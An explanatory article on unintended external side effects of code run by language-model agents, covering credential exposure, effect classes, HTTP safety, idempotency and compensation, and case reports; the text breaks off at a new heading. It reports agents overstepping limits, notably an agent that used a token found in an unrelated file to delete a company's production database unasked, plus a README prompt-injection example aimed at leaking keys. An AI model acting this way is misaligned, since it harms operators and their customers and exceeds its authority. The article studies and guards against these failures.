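# Unintended external side effects of code that language-model agents run

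## What an external side effect is and how an agent's code causes one

A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program around it carries the action out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Very often the action is a piece of code. Code can add up a column or rename a file, and it can also send an email, charge a card, rent a server or change a record in another company's database. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) say the main difference between agents and plain models is that agents execute code, modify databases and call APIs (the interfaces through which one program requests a service from another), while plain models passively generate text.

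An external side effect is a change that running code makes outside its workspace, meaning the files and processes that belong to the task. Examples include a delivered message, an altered record, a charge and a new cloud server. Often such a change is the purpose of the task. It is a problem when the operator did not want it. The operator is the person or organisation that the agent runs for and whose credentials it uses.

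### From the request to the effect

The model writes commands, and a separate program called the harness runs them. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation of a tool that gives the company's Claude models a command line, describes the process. The model replies with a block that names a command, and the harness, which is the developer's application, runs the command in a shell session and returns the output to the model as text. The harness keeps the session open between commands, so files, the working directory and environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to each program) carry over to the next one.

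In a worked example from Anthropic, a user asks for a script that fetches a joke from a web service, and the model requests three commands: install a package, write the script to a file, and run the script. The first and third connect to other people's machines, while the second only writes to disk, but the format of the commands doesn't show this difference. Fetching a joke is harmless. If the script instead asked a payment service to create a charge, the exchange between model and harness would look much the same.

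*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) divides the effects of a coding agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing shell commands, and rates execution as by far the broadest. An unrestricted command runs with the user's privileges and can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's version history or install packages.

### How the code comes by credentials

Most services require a key, password or token before a caller can change anything. The agent's code usually finds one that somebody left, for another purpose, in a place the code can read.

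Commands that an agent runs most often get credentials from environment variables. On Unix systems, a process inherits the variables of the process that started it. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that Claude Code, the company's command-line coding agent, writes values from its settings file into its own process environment, which its subprocesses inherit. Security Boulevard's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code* (2026) points out that a developer who puts Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys in that file, so that the agent can reach its model through Amazon, also gives the keys to every command the agent runs. Any AWS command then authenticates as the developer and can do whatever the developer's account is permitted to do. Claude Code adds no limit of its own, so the potential damage depends on how narrow the account's permissions are.

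A script can also read a .env file, a plain text file in the project folder where programmers keep keys. It can call a command-line tool that the operator logged in to weeks ago, because the tool stores a token on the machine and uses it for later commands. Even a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses code can reach, may leave such files readable. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the default is read access to the entire computer, except certain denied directories.

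The Codex coding agent can filter the environment variables it passes to subprocesses, under a policy described in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), the user first chooses to pass on all variables, a core set or none. A filter then removes those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in the name, and after that the user's own patterns apply. The name filter misses a variable called DATABASE_URL, which often contains a password. It also doesn't stop a script from opening a .env file itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that under every harness tested, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, including API keys. When the testers asked real models to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it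 every time.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for this situation, in which any shell command can use the credentials, whatever the command is for. In the paper's example, an attacker plants instructions in a project's README file that steer the agent into sending the keys away. But the paper also notes that such risks arise when the agent uses its tools correctly and exploits no software flaw.

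The service receives a well-formed request with a valid key. The key is its only means of identifying the sender, so it treats the request as the operator's own and records the message, order or server under the operator's account.

### What makes an effect unintended

An effect is unintended when the operator did not request it and the request did not imply it. For example, a change to a live server is intended if the operator asked the agent to deploy a website, but unintended if the operator asked for a bug fix. Some requests are less clear, and reasonable people would disagree about whether "Sort out Thursday's meeting with Priya" includes writing to Priya.

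*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "collateral damage" for runs in which an agent finishes the requested work but also takes an unauthorised action with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object, widening the scope or contacting an unintended recipient. An evaluation that checks only whether the task was finished would score those runs as successes. The definition does not require harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives the example of an unauthorised reaction to one's own pull request (a proposed change to a code base), which exceeds the assignment but does no direct harm to safety or privacy.

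Two related problems do not count as unintended external side effects. If the operator asks for a spam campaign and the agent runs it, the effect is external and harmful, but the operator intended it. If the agent writes a faulty function or leaves stray files in the project, the result is wrong but stays in the workspace, where the operator can inspect and discard it. This second problem is common. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents left unrequested test or drafting scripts in up to 79% of runs on one group of tasks. The benchmark also counts unrequested installation of dependencies, which is a borderline case because the package is installed in the workspace but may run its own code during installation.

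### Four effect classes

Some external calls matter far more than others. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort calls by their effect on the world. They assigned one of four effect classes to every tool in EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop they built, where they train and test small models.

| Effect class | What the call does | Calendar | Email | Orders and payment |
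|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | – | Estimate a delivery |
| Read | Looks at state without changing it | Find events | List emails | Look up an order |
| Write | Changes state in a way that a later call can correct | Create or move an event | – | Add to cart, change the delivery address |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event | Send an email | Place and pay for an order, cancel it, refund it |

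Each class of call has its own rule. An agent doesn't need to make a pure call when it already knows the value, and it should not repeat a read unless a write has happened since. It should read a thing before writing to it. Before making a destructive call, it should propose the call and wait for the user to confirm.

Kovalenko and Redchych classify calls by consequence rather than mechanism, and count any call that removes data, reaches other people or moves money as destructive. Sending an email is therefore destructive, even though in storage terms it only adds a message to the mailbox. The sender can delete the copy in the Sent folder, but the recipients will still have read theirs. A calendar entry is harder to classify than the table suggests. Adding an entry to one's own calendar is a plain write, but if the entry has guests and the calendar service mails them invitations, the call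 has reached other people and is destructive too.

Payments raise a different difficulty because they can be refunded. A refund compensates for the payment, offsetting it without erasing it, and it appears in the bottom row too because it also moves money. *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks calls with effects that are hard to reverse, scores calls by how reversible they are. A call with a true inverse scores its full weight $w_a$. A call that a later action can only compensate for scores $w_a(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is what the compensation fails to restore. A call annotated as an external side effect scores zero. On this scale a refundable payment would presumably fall somewhere in the middle, while an email is at the bottom.

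A separate flag records whether a call is idempotent, meaning that making it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as making it once. The effect class does not determine this flag. Moving an event to three o'clock and creating an event are both writes, but only the move is idempotent, because repeating the creation produces a duplicate. Among destructive calls, cancelling an order is idempotent, while sending an email or paying for a new order is not, so an accidental repeat does further damage.

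Concern about side effects predates agents that write code. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and therefore knocks over a vase in its path. Since nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, they considered penalising "change to the environment" in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed one such penalty for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step the agent receives $r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$: the task reward $r$, minus a weight $\beta$ times the distance $d$ between the state it has produced and a baseline state $s'$, which would have followed if it had done nothing at that step. Their distance is the average loss, over all states, in how easily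 the agent can still reach each one, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised more than breaking one. They tested this in small grid worlds, where a program can enumerate the states and simulate doing nothing. Code that calls a mail service can do neither, because the recipients' inboxes are not in any state it observes and nobody can rerun events without the email. The penalty is also part of a training reward, which an operator who rents a finished model cannot change. Even a perfect distance measure might not distinguish an invoice the operator asked for from one she did not, since both may change the world by the same amount. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes the task requires, but a one-line request to an agent includes no such reward. Impact penalties also have unsolved problems within reinforcement learning. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans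 (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing can itself be unsafe, as it is for a car on a highway, that some penalties reward an agent for undoing its own work, and that the size of a change does not show whether it is harmful.

### An invented example: the newsletter test

Suppose a small shop keeps a .env file next to its code, with the key of its live mail service and the address of its live customer database. This is the production system, the one that real users depend on; a more careful shop would also have a staging system, a copy for testing. The owner asks an agent to write a function that sends the newsletter and to check that it works. The agent writes the function and then this test. (The shop, the script and the function names are all invented.)

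```python
 1  import os
 2  from dotenv import load_dotenv
 3  from shop import MailClient, load_subscribers, send_newsletter
 4
 5  load_dotenv()
 6
 7  def test_send_newsletter():
 8      client = MailClient(os.environ["MAIL_API_KEY"])
 9      people = load_subscribers(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
10      result = send_newsletter(client, people, subject="Test issue")
11      assert result.accepted == len(people)
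```

The model then runs `pytest`, a standard program for running tests, through the harness. Line 5 copies the contents of the .env file into the environment, and line 8 reads the production key. Line 9 fetches the real customer list, which changes nothing. The side effect occurs on line 10, when the mail service accepts the whole batch and starts to deliver it. Line 11 checks whether the number of accepted messages equals the number of subscribers. It does, so the test passes.

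The test passes because the mail went out. With a made-up key, the service would have rejected the request and the test would have failed. The output returned to the model correctly shows one passing test. The owner finds out about the emails when customers start to reply. If the agent changes a heading and reruns the tests, every customer gets a second copy.

A programmer who saw the danger would have replaced the mail client with a fake one that records messages without sending them, but there was no mention of this in the owner's request or the code.

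### Five routes

Agents' code arrives at unintended effects by at least five routes, and a single incident can involve several of them.

1. The agent does more than the operator asked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* draws on 44 real cases of this kind from forums, news reports, policy documents and research. How the operator phrases the request seems to matter a great deal. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of harmless, properly authorised tasks in which the experimenters deleted the explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The review takes this as a sign that the agent had matched a sentence in the prompt and had not inferred the limits from the task.

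2. The agent mistakes production for a test system, as in the newsletter example. The two systems often run the same code and return answers in the same format, and the value of one variable may decide which of them a script contacts.

3. The agent repeats a call. A typical cause is a lost answer: the charge goes through, the confirmation never arrives, the harness reports a timeout, and trying again looks sensible. Kovalenko and Redchych cite work by Li (2026) in which frontier agents repeated a write in more than half of the episodes where the first attempt was still in flight or had arrived twice. A plain error message can have a similar result with small models. The experiments in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) showed that the record of a failed call made every model tested more likely to write the same call again.

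4. The agent runs a dependency that acts on its own. A package may carry an install script, code that runs on the user's machine during installation, or it may send telemetry, usage data that goes to the software's maker. Neither shows in the code that the agent wrote. Telemetry is ordinary enough that Codex itself, by default, periodically sends anonymous usage and health data to OpenAI.

5. The agent leaves paid resources running. The call that creates a cloud server may return within seconds, and the charges continue until somebody deletes the server. Restarting the agent's shell session clears away the processes in it, according to Anthropic, but a rented server is not one of those processes. The operator may even have asked for the server. What she did not ask for is the bill for the weeks after the job was done.

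## Theory: what can be known about a call before and after it runs

An operator can try to find out what a call does before it runs, from the code and any labels the call carries, and afterwards, from the reply, if one arrives.

### Safe methods in HTTP

Most web services take calls over HTTP, and every HTTP request starts with a method, such as GET or POST. The method is the web's closest equivalent to an effect label, so a harness might, as a precaution, allow every GET request and ask the operator before sending any other kind.

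*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, calls a method "safe" when its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe, while POST, PUT and DELETE are not. The label is meant to let programs such as search engine crawlers follow links automatically without causing harm. An agent exploring an unfamiliar API is in much the same position as a crawler.

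The definition covers only what the client asks for, not what the server does. Fielding gives two examples of safe requests that still have side effects. Most servers log every request, and the log may eventually fill the disk and bring the server down. A click on an advertisement charges the advertiser. The client requested neither effect, so it can't be held accountable for them. Twenty years earlier, Fielding (2002) wrote more bluntly on a mailing list that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, but not its results, and that if someone loses property, in which he includes money, the implementation is at fault. Baker (2013) likewise described safety as a property of the request message alone.

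So the label mainly determines who is to blame. Protocols need such a rule because people would otherwise be afraid to write crawlers. The label is less useful to an operator who wants to know whether a record will still exist after the call.

### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on Signal v. Noise, the blog of the software company 37signals, reports that users of the company's new personal organiser, Backpack, complained that their pages were disappearing. The company traced the losses to the accelerator, which was following links labelled "delete this". The links had a JavaScript confirmation dialogue, but the accelerator bypassed it by fetching each link's address directly.

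Some details are uncertain. *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reports deleted accounts, while the blog post describes disappearing pages. Marissa Mayer of Google at first called most of the reports she had seen about web applications unsubstantiated, and blog readers who tried to reproduce the fault got mixed results. One had delete links on his admin pages and lost nothing, while another wrote that the accelerator had deleted sales leads from his company's database. Still, 37signals blocked the program within half an hour of finding the cause, and after hearing the details, Mayer acknowledged that Google might have to redesign it.

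Google had tried to avoid this. According to Mayer, the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because links that perform an action usually have one. 37signals' delete links apparently did not. A harness that predicts a command's effects from its text relies on the same kind of rule.

Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded to Hicks that deletions belong behind buttons and not links (a button can send a POST). But the rule at the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take an action, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the standards define SHOULD NOT to allow exceptions with a valid reason. David Heinemeier Hansson, a developer at 37signals, argued in the comments that many applications had treated a login as such a reason. Crawlers could not log in, so only people reached the delete links. The accelerator worked behind the login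 because it ran on the user's own computer, and an agent with the operator's credentials works there too.

The current standard is stricter. If an address such as "page?do=delete" selects an unsafe action, the owner of the address must disable that action for GET. Not everyone follows this rule. In a draft on how HTTP software repeats requests, Nottingham notes that many GET requests have side effects.

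### POST requests that only read

The label can also fail to show that a request is harmless. A search with many conditions may be too long for an address, and addresses tend to end up in logs and bookmarks, which can expose a private query. Developers therefore often send searches by POST, which carries the content separately from the address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) observe in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that nobody can then recognise the request as a harmless query without specific knowledge of the server.

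GraphQL, a widely used language for requesting data from web services, makes this the normal case. A GraphQL service usually has a single address, and clients send both their reads (queries) and their changes (mutations) to it by POST:

```
POST /graphql   {"query": "query { order(id: 17) { status } }"}
POST /graphql   {"query": "mutation { cancelOrder(id: 17) { status } }"}
```

The first request looks up an order and the second cancels it. Both use the same method and address, and both carry their text in a JSON field named "query". A guard can tell them apart only by parsing that text. The second request contains the word "mutation", but this is again a label that the service's developers chose, and a careless developer can write a query that changes something.

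Reschke and colleagues' remedy is a new method, QUERY, which became a proposed internet standard in June 2026. A QUERY request carries content as a POST does, but the standard defines it as safe and idempotent, so software may cache the answer or repeat the request after a failure. Where services adopt it, a harness will at least be able to tell a declared search from other requests. As with GET, the declaration covers only what the client asks for.

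### Facts that are not in the code

Even a perfect label for each method would leave much unknown about what a line of code will do, because its effect depends on things outside that line.

A call's effect can depend on the credential it uses. Some payment services accept test requests and real ones at the same address, and the key determines whether money moves. The line `create_charge(card, 500)` therefore makes a test charge or a real one depending on which key the process loaded at startup. Similarly, the value of `DATABASE_URL` determined whether the newsletter test loaded real customers.

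A call can also set off other operations. The command `npm test` runs the commands that the project defines under that name, and those may start other scripts. When a call reaches a remote service, the chain continues there, where the caller can't follow it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses the example of booking a flight. The booking is a single operation for the agent, but the provider runs it as a workflow of unknown depth, made up of operations that the agent never sees.

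Some calls are clearly reads but still have side effects. A query to a metered database adds to the bill even though it changes no data. A password-reset link often works only once, so an agent that opens it as a test can use it up. Many message queues deliver each message to one reader and then delete it, so a script that reads the queue just to inspect it can take an order away from the program that should have processed it. One reader of the 37signals post had built systems in which opening a record for editing locked it for everybody else, so a program that opened every record would have locked out the whole office. A web programmer told Hicks that he could not stay signed in to his Apple mail account while the accelerator was running, and he blamed the accelerator for following the sign-out link on every page.

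### Effect systems

Compiler designers have a method for working out a program's effects before it runs. An ordinary type system lets a compiler check in advance that, say, the program never divides a word by a number. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) extended this checking from values to effects. Kovalenko and Redchych describe such type-and-effect systems as annotating each expression with the regions of memory it reads and writes, which lets the compiler tell which computations are pure and which it may reorder.

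The compiler works upwards from the smallest parts. In a common modern notation, $e : \tau\,!\,\varepsilon$ means that the expression $e$ produces a value of type $\tau$ and may have the effects in the set $\varepsilon$. The type of a function includes the effects of running it, written above the arrow in $\tau_1 \xrightarrow{\varepsilon} \tau_2$. The rule for a function call is then

$$\frac{f : (\tau_1 \xrightarrow{\varepsilon} \tau_2)\,!\,\varepsilon_1 \qquad x : \tau_1\,!\,\varepsilon_2}{f(x) : \tau_2\,!\,(\varepsilon_1 \cup \varepsilon_2 \cup \varepsilon)}$$

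A call may have any effect that comes from evaluating the function, evaluating its argument, or running the function on that argument. If someone labels `send_newsletter` with "sends mail", the label passes to the test that calls it and from there to anything that runs the test. The compiler gives an if-statement the effects of both branches because it cannot determine which one will run, so a program gets the label even if the branch that sends mail can never run.

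The method spreads labels through a program, but somebody has to supply the first ones. Kovalenko and Redchych do this by hand for the tools in their simulated office. Each tool has a "footprint", a list of what it reads and writes. The tool that updates an event reads and writes that one event, and the tool that searches the calendar reads all of them. If $R_i$ and $W_i$ are the things that call $i$ reads and writes, two calls can change places without altering the outcome when

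$$W_1 \cap (R_2 \cup W_2) = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad W_2 \cap R_1 = \varnothing.$$

When an analyser does not know an argument in advance, it has to assume that the call might touch every event.

Their analysis can settle such questions because they keep the programs very simple. A later call can do nothing with an earlier result except pick out a field, and there are no loops or arithmetic. Agents in ordinary use write Python and shell scripts, which have both and carry no effect labels. An analyser could correctly label Python's function for sending web requests "uses the network", but that label would cover both fetching a weather forecast and making a bank transfer.

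### Why no analyser gets every program right

For full programming languages there is also a mathematical barrier. Rice's theorem (1953) says that no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has some particular property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The argument for email is short. Suppose there were an analyser that could always tell whether a program sends an email. Take any program P that sends none, and put it in front of a line that does:

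```python
run(P)
send_email()
```

Suppose a program runs another program, P, and sends an email only if P finishes. An analyser that could always predict whether the email will be sent could also determine whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

An analyser that must classify every program as harmful or harmless will therefore get some wrong. Its designer can make it flag every program it cannot prove harmless, which will include some harmless ones, or flag only those it can prove harmful, which will miss some harmful ones.

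The theorem probably matters less in practice than it seems to. Most scripts that agents write are short, and the theorem does not rule out an analyser that is right about every short script. Missing facts are the bigger obstacle. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not tell from the script alone whether a GET request to a company's server deletes a page.

Suppose that an agent working for the newsletter shop proposes three shell commands:

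```sh
1  curl "$API/invites/8f3a/accept"
2  curl -X POST "$API/orders/search" -d '{"status": "refunded"}'
3  make check
```

`curl` sends a web request, which is a GET by default. Line 1 is a GET that accepts an invitation, and line 2 is a POST that looks up some orders. Line 3 contains no web address. There, `make` runs the commands listed under "check" in a file called Makefile, and in this shop those commands include the newsletter test.

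A guard that decides by HTTP method wrongly allows line 1 and wrongly stops line 2, and it cannot judge line 3, which has no method. A guard that stops whatever it cannot prove harmless stops all three. Only line 2 is stopped wrongly, but the guard will also stop all other test runs, and the owner may well start approving its requests without reading them. A guard that checks against a list of known dangerous commands allows all three, so it misses lines 1 and 3.

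A person or a language model would do better on the first two lines, because "accept" and "search" are good hints. To tell what line 3 does, either would have to open the Makefile, then the test, then the shop's own library, and finally check which key is in the .env file. Line 1 is also uncertain, because `$API` may point to a staging system where the invitation is a dummy.

### What happened and what the runtime observed

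Masinter (2002) recalled from the HTTP working group's discussions that most use cases only required knowing after the fact whether a request was safe. Holtman (1998), in *The Safe Response Header Field*, had proposed a line that a server could add to its response to indicate whether repeating the request would be safe. Such a line doesn't help an agent on the first call, and the agent never receives it if the response is lost.

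Trofimov and Novikov start from lost responses. They model an agent's work as a history that separates events from observations. Events record the agent's attempts at operations and whether each attempt produces an effect in the world. Observations are made by the runtime, their word for the program that issues the calls (called the harness here). After each attempt, the runtime's observation is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". It is "unknown" when the runtime cannot determine whether the attempt took effect, even though a payment, for example, has either gone through or not.

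A workflow is a series of calls with a common purpose, such as completing an order. It ends when the runtime commits it (declares it done) or aborts it. Trofimov and Novikov ask whether the effects that remain in the world fit that ending, which is a different question from whether each call succeeded.

In their main example the agent calls `pay_invoice` and no acknowledgment arrives. The harness reports a timeout, and the agent must do something next.

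| Next step | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The supplier gets the money twice | Correct |
| Assume success and complete the order | Correct | The order is complete and the invoice unpaid |
| Refund and abort the order | The money comes back | A refund for a payment that never took place |
| Abort the order without a refund | The payment stands, for an order that no longer exists | Correct |

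Every row of the table includes a bad outcome. Trofimov and Novikov call the double payment a duplicated effect, the unpaid invoice a missing effect and the baseless refund an orphaned compensation. They count the blind refund as a violation even when the payment did go through and the outcome is correct, because the runtime issued the refund without knowing whether the payment had gone through. Waiting avoids all of these errors, but only while the agent leaves the order open.

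Banks and databases have resolved doubtful outcomes for decades with a recovery protocol, which the participants run until they agree on what happened. A third-party tool runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool provides a way to determine it.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the problem as a condition on the interface. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the two possible histories, $\Gamma(h)$ what the interface shows the agent after $h$, and $A(h)$ the set of next steps that are safe after $h$. The agent is stuck when

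$$\Gamma(h) = \Gamma(h') \quad\text{and}\quad A(h) \cap A(h') = \varnothing.$$

If the order has to go ahead, the safe step is to continue if the payment went through and to pay if it didn't, but the timeout looks the same in both cases. A more capable model may guess better which case is more likely, but it cannot be certain of choosing correctly because it never received the information that distinguishes them.

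### The other five anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight anomalies. The first three are the errors that follow a lost reply. The other five can occur even when every call returns a clear answer.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue | An aborted workflow leaves an effect behind | The trip is off, but the ticket is non-refundable | A working undo, or holding the effect back |
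| Premature effect | An effect goes out before the decision it depends on | An offer letter leaves before approval, which the employer then denies | A preview, or a hold that expires |
| Contaminated effect | A lasting effect relies on one that the agent later withdraws | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent has cancelled | Tracking which effect depends on which |
| Conflicting effects | Two independent runs change the same thing, and the result depends on the order | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates from the same starting version | Something that puts the changes in order |
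| Phantom | An outsider's reaction outlasts the effect that caused it | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then retracts | Control over who sees the effect, and when |

Residue is the easiest to run into. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both calls work correctly, but the total is over budget, so the agent aborts the trip. It can cancel the hotel but not the flight.

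Whether a premature effect is an error depends on what the operator will accept. An operator who is willing to send first and retract later need not count the early offer letter as an error, but one who wants no speculative messages must hold it back.

Trofimov and Novikov do not claim that their list is complete, but they conjecture that every loss of control their model can represent falls into one of three families: uncertain outcomes, the structure of a single workflow, and interaction with others. They leave out planning mistakes (such as booking the wrong city), security violations and tools with wrong labels, and so exclude a large share of unintended effects. The catalogue has no entry for the newsletter test, for instance, where the mail service confirmed the call and the harness received the confirmation, but nobody had wanted the call. The catalogue applies best to repeated calls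 and hardly applies when an agent does more than the operator asked.

### Four limits with black-box tools

An agent can call a black-box tool but cannot see or influence what happens inside it. Trofimov and Novikov name four things that no runtime built on such tools can guarantee.

1. After an ambiguous call, no runtime can both bring the workflow to an end and guarantee that it avoids the errors in the payment table, unless the tool offers some way to establish what happened. Over an unreliable connection the caller may never learn in bounded time whether an effect took place.

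2. If two runs make conflicting changes and neither change can be undone, no general repair exists. The usual repair is to undo one change and apply it again in the right order. What remains is to prevent the conflict, by having something queue the changes before they go out.

3. Once an outsider has seen an effect and acted on it, retracting the effect does not retract the reaction. Only control over what outsiders see, exercised beforehand, helps.

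4. A runtime cannot release several irreversible effects on different tools as a single unit. If it crashes after the first release and before the second, it may be unable either to finish the job or to take back the first half. To avoid this, each tool would have to support a "prepare" step, in which it promises to carry out the action, followed by a separate "commit".

Trofimov and Novikov present these as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work. The first and fourth closely resemble textbook results on distributed databases, so they are unlikely to be false. The third is nearly true by definition. The exact wording matters most for the second, because particular operations may have their own repairs. For example, a third post on a company blog can often fix two conflicting ones.

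### Idempotency keys and status endpoints

The first limit holds "unless the tool offers some way to establish what happened", and tools can offer this with little extra work. According to Wang, the service can either make the two histories look different or make the same next step safe in both.

An idempotency key is an example of the second approach. It is an identifier that the caller chooses for one operation and sends with every attempt. If the service has not seen the key before, it makes the payment and stores the result under the key. Otherwise, it returns the stored result without making another payment. "Pay again" is now correct in both columns of the table, because the second attempt either makes the missing payment or returns the result of the first one. In Wang's experiments, interfaces that spelled out effects in this way reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

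The caller has to handle the key properly:

```python
key = f"pay-invoice-{invoice_id}"
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        return pay(invoice_id, idempotency_key=key)
    except Timeout:
        pass
```

If the programmer created a random key inside the loop, each attempt would have its own key and the service would treat the attempts as separate payments. An agent can also make this mistake by writing a new script after a timeout, if that script generates a new key. It is safer to derive the key from something that outlives the script, such as the invoice number, provided the invoice needs only one payment.

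The service also could not reliably detect duplicates by comparing the text of requests. Trofimov and Novikov point out that repeating a non-deterministic operation can produce a different effect instead of a second copy. A model that retries sending an email may reword it, and the customer then receives two emails with roughly the same content.

The service has to store the key and make the payment as one step, or a crash in between will leave a payment with no key on record. It must also answer a duplicate request with the original result. If it silently drops the duplicate, the supplier is not paid twice, but the agent still does not know whether to complete the order.

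A status endpoint takes the other approach and lets the caller tell the histories apart by asking what became of an operation. If the payment went through, the agent completes the order, and if it failed for good, the agent pays again. The caller should choose the operation's reference before making the call, because a reference that the service assigns in its reply is lost if the reply is lost. An answer of "not found" may only mean that the request is still on its way, so it helps only if the service can rule out that the first attempt will still take effect.

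In *HTTP Semantics*, Fielding advises clients not to automatically repeat a non-idempotent request, such as a POST, unless they know that the specific request is idempotent or can detect that the first one never took effect. Jena has drafted a standard header for idempotency keys, which would let a client know that a request is idempotent. Some clients currently guess, and resend a POST if the connection closes before any reply arrives. Nottingham concludes that no web application can count on a request arriving only once. An agent's code can therefore produce a duplicate request even when neither the model nor the script called for a retry, because the underlying software resends requests automatically.

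The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents discover and call external tools, provides only part of this. A server can mark a tool as idempotent, but the mark is advisory and includes no idempotency key. Trofimov and Novikov found in a census of published tools that such marks are coarse hints. A November 2025 revision added experimental "tasks", in which the server returns a handle that the caller can use to ask for the status later. If the reply containing the handle is lost, the agent doesn't know whether the server accepted the request.

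### Compensation

If an unwanted effect can't be erased, the remaining option is to compensate for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) gave compensation a standard form, the saga. The programmer divides a long job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and writes a compensating step $C_i$ for each. If step $T_{k+1}$ fails, the system runs $C_k, \dots, C_1$ to offset the completed steps in reverse order. If the job is booking a trip, $C_1$ might cancel the flight and $C_2$ the hotel.

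Running a saga requires knowing which steps took effect, and a lost reply leaves that uncertain. The compensating step can resolve the uncertainty by checking first. For example, a refund tool that looks up the payment and returns money only if it finds one is safe to call when the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov do not count such a call as an orphaned compensation, since the runtime no longer relies on a guess about whether the payment happened. The refund is also an external call whose reply can be lost, so it needs its own idempotency key.

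The compensating step must also exist and work. Cancelling a non-refundable ticket succeeds but returns no money, so a runtime that checks only whether the cancellation call succeeded will record the purchase as reversed. None of the agent runtimes that Trofimov and Novikov reviewed prevents all eight anomalies, and none controls how outsiders react.

In some tasks, an agent can learn the effects of an action only by taking it. For example, an agent that negotiates a price with a supplier for its user cannot preview the supplier's response to an offer. The agent can keep the option to withdraw the offer, but the supplier may have ordered parts before the agent withdraws it.

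## Case reports: messages, posts and changes to live systems

In the four cases below, an agent sent requests that its operator had not asked for, or had asked for so loosely that the result was a surprise. The services mostly did what the requests specified, as the mail service did in the newsletter test. None of these cases involved a lost reply.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that the founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

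The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from its cloud provider, Railway. Crane says nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used `curl` to send Railway this GraphQL mutation, by POST to the same address as any other query:

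```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request identifies the volume only by a string of characters, so it does not show whether the volume belongs to staging or production.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account.

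The call took nine seconds and deleted the production data. It apparently deleted the backups too, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane doesn't describe how he found out, but within ten minutes he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

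Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back because they describe different days. According to Gizmodo, the company had to use a three-month-old backup, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, and he had restored the old backup, which lacked three months of reservations. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". He adds that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but he does not say outright which copy Railway used. The claim that nothing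 is missing comes from Railway, as Crane did not say in his short announcement how complete the recovery was.

### The Antigravity report

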